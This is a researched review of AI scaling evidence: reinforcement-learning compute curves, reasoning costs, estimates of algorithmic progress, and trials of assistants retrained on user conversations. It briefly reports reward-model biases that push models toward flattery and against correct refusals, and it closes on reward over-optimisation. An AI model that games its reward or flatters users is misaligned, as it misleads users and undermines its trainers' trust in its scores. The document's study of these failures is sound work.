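The largest public experiment is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, and tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of its training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

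R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, a model that has made half of its possible gain would reach 80% of it with twice the compute and 99% with ten times the compute, so compute beyond that would add almost nothing.

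In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the model's performance up to 100,000. Some other methods did better early in training but had lower performance ceilings, so a developer who judged a short trial only by its latest score could choose the wrong method.

The ceiling of the best method was 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. This limit applies only to one model, method and set of problems. With an earlier version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first. A larger model beat the smaller one's results using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

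Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a different curve in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained 63 Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on over 50,000 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell along a power law as compute increased, and the curve had no ceiling short of a perfect score. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage grew much more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. Results from models up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The same form of curve fitted Llama 3 models, which come from a different developer.

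An S-curve and a power law can look alike over a limited range. Khatri and colleagues have stronger evidence of flattening because they extended their runs to check it, but their models practiced repeatedly on one fixed set of problems. Neither experiment shows what happens when a developer keeps adding new problems as well as compute. Tan and colleagues did find that, for a fixed amount of practice, a model could see each problem up to 25 times without a clear loss in performance, although it overfitted at 100.

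Reinforcement learning compute also improves a model more when the model starts out stronger. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with more pretraining performed better at the start and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. For small compute budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining. As budgets grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

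The gain depended on how Shen and colleagues measured success. Reinforcement learning consistently raised the chance that a single attempt was right. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right, and sometimes lowered it. Much of the training therefore made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, although on hard puzzles it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent. Someone who asks an assistant a question once would benefit from either kind of improvement.

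### Longer reasoning

The effect of longer reasoning at inference is easier to test, because the parameters stay the same. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a technique that stops a model's reasoning at a chosen length by inserting a marker that ends it. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. A 32-billion-parameter model did better on reasoning-heavy tasks when it had more tokens to work with.

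The gain from longer reasoning varies a great deal with the task. On mathematics competitions, 100 times more reasoning often raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Longer reasoning helps much less on questions that mostly require knowing facts, because it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on such questions, OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6% on one test when their limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smaller limit had cut them off before they finished.

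Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks how a model's answer changes as it continues to reason, and finds that models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Writing 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as writing 500, so a company that always used the longest setting would pay more for worse answers to some questions.

### Ord's cost argument

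Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that both of these newer ways of using compute need a lot of it to improve a model. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* stresses that a straight line on such a chart means compute must rise exponentially for accuracy to improve in equal steps.

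In the first chart, 100 times more reasoning at inference raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. In the second, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or about 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

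Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers used so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. Training budgets growing 5× a year take about a year to increase that much. Ord estimated that this tenfold increase would bring the same benefit as letting the old model reason for three times as long. He thought that xAI's spending on reinforcement learning had reached the level of pretraining with Grok 4 and that its competitors were not far behind.

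Letting a model reason for longer avoids that training cost, but the company pays for the extra reasoning on every request. It can spread the cost of training over all its users. Ord concludes that much of the further improvement will come from giving models more time to reason, at a cost that may rise as fast as the gains.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used METR's tests to estimate each model's hourly cost, dividing the cost of a task by the time a human would need for it. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 per human hour at its most economical task length, but $350 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. A human engineer cost about $120. GPT-5's cost rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, and his chart covers few models. The evidence is stronger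 for the claim that performance near a model's limit is expensive than for a trend over time.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that extra reasoning is often the more efficient use of compute, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the total cost. At that estimated rate, a result whose reasoning now costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two to three years. Epoch AI adds that the trend might slow, and that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real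 work.

Epoch AI also objects that the figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts for one company's early models. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as that of a common older method. A developer that made the same improvement would change Ord's ratio greatly. This objection seems stronger than the one about falling prices because it applies to the ratio itself, while falling prices only shorten the wait.

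Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost per task can rise. A model may spend more per unit of work, or it may do longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. If a new model does a task twice as long for twice the money, its cost relative to a human's hasn't changed, and the improvement didn't come from spending more per unit of work. Ord's hourly figures allow for this, so the disagreement is about whether new models also improve at the low end of their cost range.

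In the most ambitious and least secure part of his argument, Ord estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He gets this figure by combining his ratio with two rough estimates of how inference trades off against training, one of which comes from board games. His near-term forecast in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* was much milder. He expected perhaps a little slowdown in 2026, with room for two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning.

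### From lower error to a useful assistant

None of these experiments involved users. The loss in predicting text counts every token equally, so a trivial word matters as much as the number that makes an answer right or wrong. Other evidence addresses whether a lower loss predicts success on particular tasks, but even a reliable prediction of success would not measure how much people value it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query solves a research problem that a $100 query can't. A smooth error curve could then hide a sudden change in value. A large gain in mathematics may also be of no use to someone who wants help with a letter.

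The experiments on reinforcement learning use problems with answers that a program can check, and the gains may be mostly limited to problems like those the model practised. Tan and colleagues' models improved on mathematics tests from outside their training set, but only marginally on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse on logic puzzles. An assistant trained on many kinds of task might generalise better, but we can't estimate how much better from a curve for mathematics.

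None of these researchers varied the amount of feedback from real users either. Their results measure what compute adds when the source of the training data stays the same, so they can't show whether retraining on conversations provides something that more compute would not.

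## Statistical estimates of compute's share in AI progress

Developers have improved their methods while adding compute, and researchers use statistics to try to separate the two effects. They collect data on models from many years, estimate how capability depends on training compute, and treat any improvement that compute doesn't explain as *algorithmic progress*.

Algorithmic progress in this sense covers everything except training compute, including new network designs, cleaner data, reinforcement learning, and any gains from retraining on a company's user conversations. None of the estimates below isolates that last source. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that extra inputs don't explain.

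### Effective compute

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, use the simplest version of the calculation:

C = k ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k sets how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If better methods raise b by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with k ln F lower by Δb, so the compute it needs falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

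Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and, two years later, another with 25 times as much, in line with the trend of 5× a year. Over the same period, its methods improve 3× a year, or 9× in total. The new model uses 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but matching it with the old methods would take 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP. The new model's effective compute is therefore 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP, 225 times that of the first model. In logarithms, compute accounts for ln 25 / ln 225, or 59%, of the growth. If methods had improved 10× a year, effective compute would have grown 2,500-fold and compute's share would have been 41%.

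### Three estimates and why they differ

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They multiplied the parameters and training text in the Chinchilla formula by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, then fitted the formula to models' errors on two standard collections of English text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

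*Algorithmic progress in language models* also estimates each factor's share with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. It attributes 60–95% of the performance gains to compute scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

Ho and colleagues reached a higher figure in 2025, using estimates of k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The estimates of k varied so much between families that the range runs from 1× to 50×.

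The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, MIRI took the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gives a fall of about 60×. MIRI expected a 20× fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

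The three studies cover different years and stages of training, so their results need not agree. The MIRI analysis also measures how little compute later developers need to match a level that someone has already reached, which is often easier than reaching it first. A later developer can use *distillation*, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a better model than the best one available.

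*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar difference between the frontier and cheaper models. Compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Technologies specific to particular developers made the compute needed for a given capability differ by up to 61-fold, but they mattered more for fitting capabilities into small, cheap models than for leading at the frontier. This is a good reason not to use MIRI's 16× or 60× as the rate at which methods advance the frontier.

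Compute's estimated share also depends on the capability level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an old method can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so new methods seem to add little. On a hard target, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, so new methods seem to account for almost all of the progress.

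Trend lines fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, on roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could read this as a fivefold monthly gain, which compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. For one level in MIRI's data, the estimate was 30,000× a year.

Other estimates are closer to 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4× from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a 3× estimate that researchers derived from falling prices. But a guess, a price trend and a fit to pretraining errors measure different things, so their agreement is weak support.

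Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, now guesses that progress in methods, including all of post-training, contributes 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. If training compute grows 5× a year, compute's share of the growth in effective compute would be 41% at 10×, 70% at 2× and 29% at 50×. Training compute is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, but it would be nearly all of it only if methods improved much more slowly than most of these studies find.

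### Gains that appear only at large scale

At 3× a year, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They began with *ablation* experiments, replacing one modern component of a small model with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the total was still below 100×.

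To check whether the savings grow with compute, they then trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design Transformers replaced, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The reducible error fell with compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. At equal error, the compute an LSTM needs therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. A Transformer with its components returned to roughly their 2017 form had an exponent of −0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

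Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Moving from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes cut it by a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360×, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives over ten years.

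The extrapolation is very long, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere between 485× and 35,860×, even if the curves match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the experiments as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large scales. That seems too strong for models this small, though the experiments make it hard to assume that an invention saves the same factor at every size.

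If the savings from better algorithms grow with compute, the contributions of algorithms and compute can't be cleanly separated. A developer that keeps the same Transformer design and only buys more chips will still appear to make algorithmic progress when measured against LSTMs, but none when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues put the apparent progress against LSTMs at 63% a year. Neither the design nor the chips would have produced the gain alone, so the credit each gets depends on the model chosen for comparison. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future.

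Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers gained most by replacing raw web text with filtered and synthetic text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by varying the model recipe and the data separately. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The data ranged from a 2019 collection of web pages to a far larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Most of the gain came from the data, though Patel and Han warn against simply concluding that work on models mattered much less. Both collections consisted of web text, so the result shows that good data is valuable in general, but not whether users' conversations are good data.

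### Why the data fit several answers

Compute and methods have both improved steadily since 2012, so their effects on capability are hard to separate. If capability rises by 0.57 units a year while compute grows 5×, the rise equals k ln 5 + Δb, and a high k with a small Δb fits as well as a low k with a large Δb. The table illustrates the problem by combining the values of k and Δb from the alternatives that Ho and colleagues tried with compute growth of 5× a year.

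| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Total | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 33% |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 49% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 55% |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 63% |

All four totals are close to the measured rise of 0.55 units a year, yet compute's share nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The last row probably overstates compute's share. Later models had both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line to all of them mixes some of the methods' effect into the estimate for compute. Estimating k within one family avoids this, but each family has only about four models.

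Differences between companies cause another bias. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, or the smallest, the fit will be wrong. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this a potentially devastating objection to his own paper.

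Even a perfect division of progress between compute and algorithms would leave out the compute used in experiments to develop those algorithms. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so testing them can take large runs. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computing had stayed as expensive as it once was, researchers would never have made most of these discoveries. The claim is hard to test but plausible, so even if compute's share is 41%, progress could slow by much more than 41% without new chips.

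### The speed-up of 2024

If growth in training compute drove most progress at the frontier, capability gains should have sped up only when compute growth did. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3× to 3.1×. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

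Ho and colleagues, using their own version of the data, also found that progress sped up in April 2024, by a factor of 1.95. Their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this finding adds only moderate support. The speed-up is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

People usually attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, but the dates fit only loosely. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, while the interval for the bend ends in August. Fitting two joined lines to data with a sudden jump can place the bend earlier than the event that caused it. But the record score had also barely risen for about a year, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then scored 132.3 in May, before any reasoning model was released. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore be recovery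 from a slow year.

No known acceleration in training compute coincided with the speed-up. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models performed as if they had been trained with about ten times the compute. With k at 0.168, a tenfold gain corresponds to 0.39 capability units, or about 9 ECI points. By December 2025 the frontier was about 12 points above the earlier trend. A single gain of that size could account for most of the difference, but keeping the slope steeper for long would take further gains, for example from more reinforcement learning.

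Compute is still a large part of this explanation. The estimates of training efficiency all leave out the extra inference compute that reasoning models use, so gains from that compute appear in the estimates as improvements in method.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A model can set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) without a larger training run. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index, while GPT-4.5, released that February, scores 137. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and judges that GPT-4.5's used more.

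The gap between the two is 0.56 capability units. With k at 0.168, closing it through training compute alone would take exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times as much compute. If reasoning accounts for a factor of 10, other improvements must account for the remaining 2.8× in a little over five months. That rate is close to Ho's guess of 10× a year, but the match means little because his guess already includes post-training and the value of k is so uncertain.

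Several explanations fit these numbers. Reinforcement learning may still have been better value than a bigger pretraining run, for the reason Ord gave. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointed reception of GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm reports that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Smaller models are also cheaper to serve, which matters more when each answer contains a long chain of reasoning. These reasons would lead a company to use its next chips for something other than a larger pretraining run, even if such a run would still have improved the model.

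Better data may also explain recent gains made without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks it is a better explanation than scale-dependent methods, which need larger training runs to produce their gains. Some of the data may have come from larger models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 also learned from a larger model's outputs, its own FLOP count leaves out part of the compute that contributed to its performance.

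## Trials of assistants trained on their own users' conversations

Companies that run popular assistants can measure what a model gains from its users by training a version on recent user behaviour and comparing it with the old one in an A/B test. This is more direct than the scaling experiments and the statistical estimates, neither of which can isolate that gain. A few companies have published results, but each tested its own product, chose which measures to report and kept the data private, so outsiders can't check the figures.

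### One cycle of retraining

The fullest public account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use the characters for entertainment and company, so the model isn't a general assistant like ChatGPT, but the paper shows each step of the cycle.

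Meta first logs conversations with the current version, then filters out those that contain identifying details or unsafe content. Far too many remain, so software groups similar prompts, discards near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. For example, at least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no single character may supply more than 3%.

Meta then pays annotators to compare pairs of replies to the sampled conversations, and trains a reward model on their choices. It also trains smaller models to predict what users do after a reply, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. To retrain the chat model, Meta generates several replies to each prompt and picks the one with the highest reward. If that reply scores well enough, Meta trains the chat model to imitate it. Meta then trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

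Before release, Meta runs the candidate on standard benchmarks, compares its replies with the old version's, and looks for faults such as needless refusals. The last test is a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. After release, Meta uses conversations with the new version as data for the next cycle.

A company can also turn behaviour into a reward without annotators. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

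0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion when the programmer's chance of accepting it exceeds that, and to show nothing otherwise. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the suggestion's size. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects many of these signals without paying anyone to rate suggestions.

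### Why the data have to be recent

The standard reinforcement learning formula for adjusting a model is correct only for on-policy data, meaning results from that model's own outputs. Cursor therefore has to release each new version of Tab to users before it can calculate the next adjustment. Logs from an older version may be full of programmers rejecting a kind of suggestion that Tab no longer makes, and they contain nothing about the suggestions the new version makes instead. One round of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours.

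Cursor does the same with Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts them into rewards, updates all the model's parameters, tests the result and releases it.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that training an assistant on recent conversations led to more engagement than training it on the same number of older ones. They trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Both copies wrote fresh replies during training, and only the conversations they replied to differed. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations did 10.6% better on engagement depth and 1.6% better on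 engagement breadth. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who had any, though Meta doesn't say what it counts as activity. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active.

### What users' behaviour reveals

Users rarely give explicit ratings. In Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, users can add a heart to a reply, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies get one. A million replies would yield about 1,000 hearts, and chance would typically move that count by about 3%. Cursor has far more data per user, but Jackson and colleagues still need large batches of interactions before they see any progress.

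Follow-up messages are more common and more informative. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages were second attempts in which the user corrected or clarified something, and only 1.25% expressed praise, so a developer that relied on praise would miss most of what users reveal.

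More data reduce random noise but not bias, and Nie and colleagues found several biases. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a reward model, which predicts these ratings, favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when the assistant is thanking them or saying good night, so the predictions favour flattery. The share of positive ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognising the topic, without judging the reply.

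The hearts on Meta AI had similar problems. They clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals.

Paid annotators follow written guidelines, but they also disagree with one another. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against single annotators' choices, a trained model matched those choices 59.02% of the time and an untrained one 59.01%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Meta nevertheless found annotators more reliable than user signals. When it trained its characters on users' conversations, it made annotators' choices the main reward. It used two user signals, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, only to help select training examples.

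### Experiments on recorded conversations

Two research teams have tested whether logs of real conversations contain enough information to improve a model. Both trained on fixed collections of logs and did not release the resulting models to users to gather more data.

Jin and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and had it regenerate the assistant's side of the WildChat conversations. In their first method, software finds follow-ups in which the user corrects or clarifies something. The model rewrites its earlier reply in response, and training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. In the second method, the model generates 64 replies to a request. A reward model scores them using a summary of that user's past preferences, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one.

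The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each user's earlier conversations and had it choose between the new model's reply and ChatGPT's original one. They also ran both methods without the information about users, so its effect can be measured separately. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions that involves no particular user.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original replies | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
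|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards without the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards with the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training on rewrites made with user feedback raised the win rate by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 points for rewrites made without it. The feedback therefore contributed 5.7 points, but only half a point on AlpacaEval 2.0. Users' histories added 3.4 points on the first test and 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Most of the improvement came from ordinary post-training on realistic requests, and the information about users mainly helped the model adapt to individual users. Ten human judges agreed with o3 that the new models were better, preferring their replies to the original Llama model's in about 73% of comparisons.

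The feedback also needed heavy filtering, because users make contradictory, careless and sometimes harmful requests. Without filtering, the gain from rewrites on the user-based test fell by about 90%. An existing reward model did much of the filtering, so the successful version depended on judgements from outside the conversations.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They calculate how likely the model was to write each token of its reply, first as normal and then with the user's next message in view. The training signal for each token is

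signal = ln(probability with the follow-up in view / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. When the model reevaluates its reply with the complaint included in its input, it gives the words of the explanation a lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its signal is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in similar replies. An unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

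The team trained four open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset selected for feedback. The gains were mostly small. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard mathematics and coding prompts, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained about half as much on AlpacaEval 2.0 and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

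Older OpenAI models, not the model being trained, wrote the replies in these conversations, so the data were off-policy. A live loop, in which a model trains on its own conversations with users, might do better. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from such a loop, but they didn't test one.

### Trials in live products

The published live results come from two companies.

| Product | Comparison | Result |
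|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | New default model and its predecessor | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher accept rate |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | A/B test | Edits that stay in the code +2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups −3.13%, waiting time −10.3% |
| Meta AI | A/B test of three versions | Love reactions +9.7% and +28% |
| Meta's AI characters | Seven-day A/B tests of eight releases | 7 of 8 positive, with best gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth |

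If Tab's 21% drop in suggestions and 28% rise in acceptance rate are both relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones. That is an improvement in a tool that interrupts people while they work, but the model may simply have become better at withholding suggestions, without writing better ones. Cursor gives no error margins and doesn't explain how it compared the two models.

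Composer's results are total changes, not gains per checkpoint. If every checkpoint increased the share of lasting edits by 2.28%, the share would double after 31 checkpoints, or in less than a week at one every five hours, and would soon pass 100%. Cursor doesn't say how many checkpoints the totals cover. It says it still releases checkpoints trained on user interactions several times a day.

For the trial on Meta AI, Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in how much the predicted chance of a heart counted towards the reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts. With a million each, a rise of 9.7% is a little over twice the random error, so the 28% rise is much less likely to be due to chance. But even a 28% rise from one heart per 1,000 replies adds only about 0.03 percentage points. Meta also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were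 more likely to return in their second week, but a heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with only 8% higher odds of returning. Even if hearts caused people to return, an extra 0.03 points would make almost no difference to how many did.

Each round of this training used 256 H100 chips for one to two days, or at most about 12,000 GPU-hours. That is 3% of the compute Khatri and colleagues used for their reinforcement learning experiments. Retraining on user signals can therefore take little compute, and the data is a by-product of serving users.

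The trials of Meta's characters have the best design, with random assignment, confidence intervals and eight releases over about nine months. Most releases brought statistically significant gains, but each combined several changes, some of which had little to do with learning from users. Creating images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in V9. In V10 the characters began to send images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for a further gain of 2.1%. A different reinforcement learning algorithm added 1.5% in a separate test. The comparison between recent and older conversations is better evidence on the value of user data, because nothing else differed between the two copies.

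In a more recent example, Shopify, whose software runs online shops, retrains an agent every day using customers' conversations but not their ratings. The agent answers merchants' questions about their stores. A language model scores the conversations by criteria that Shopify's experts set, and other companies' most advanced models suggest how to repair the bad ones. The agent then trains on the repaired versions, so much of its teaching comes from larger models, though merchants supply the difficult cases. Shopify says the agent outperforms those advanced models and could cost about $1 million a year to run instead of $27 million, but it gives no A/B results.

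### How rewards went wrong

A reward model learns from a limited set of replies and can be badly wrong about replies unlike them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely whether or not the score is right. As a company trains harder against the reward model, the reward model overrates a larger share of the resulting replies.

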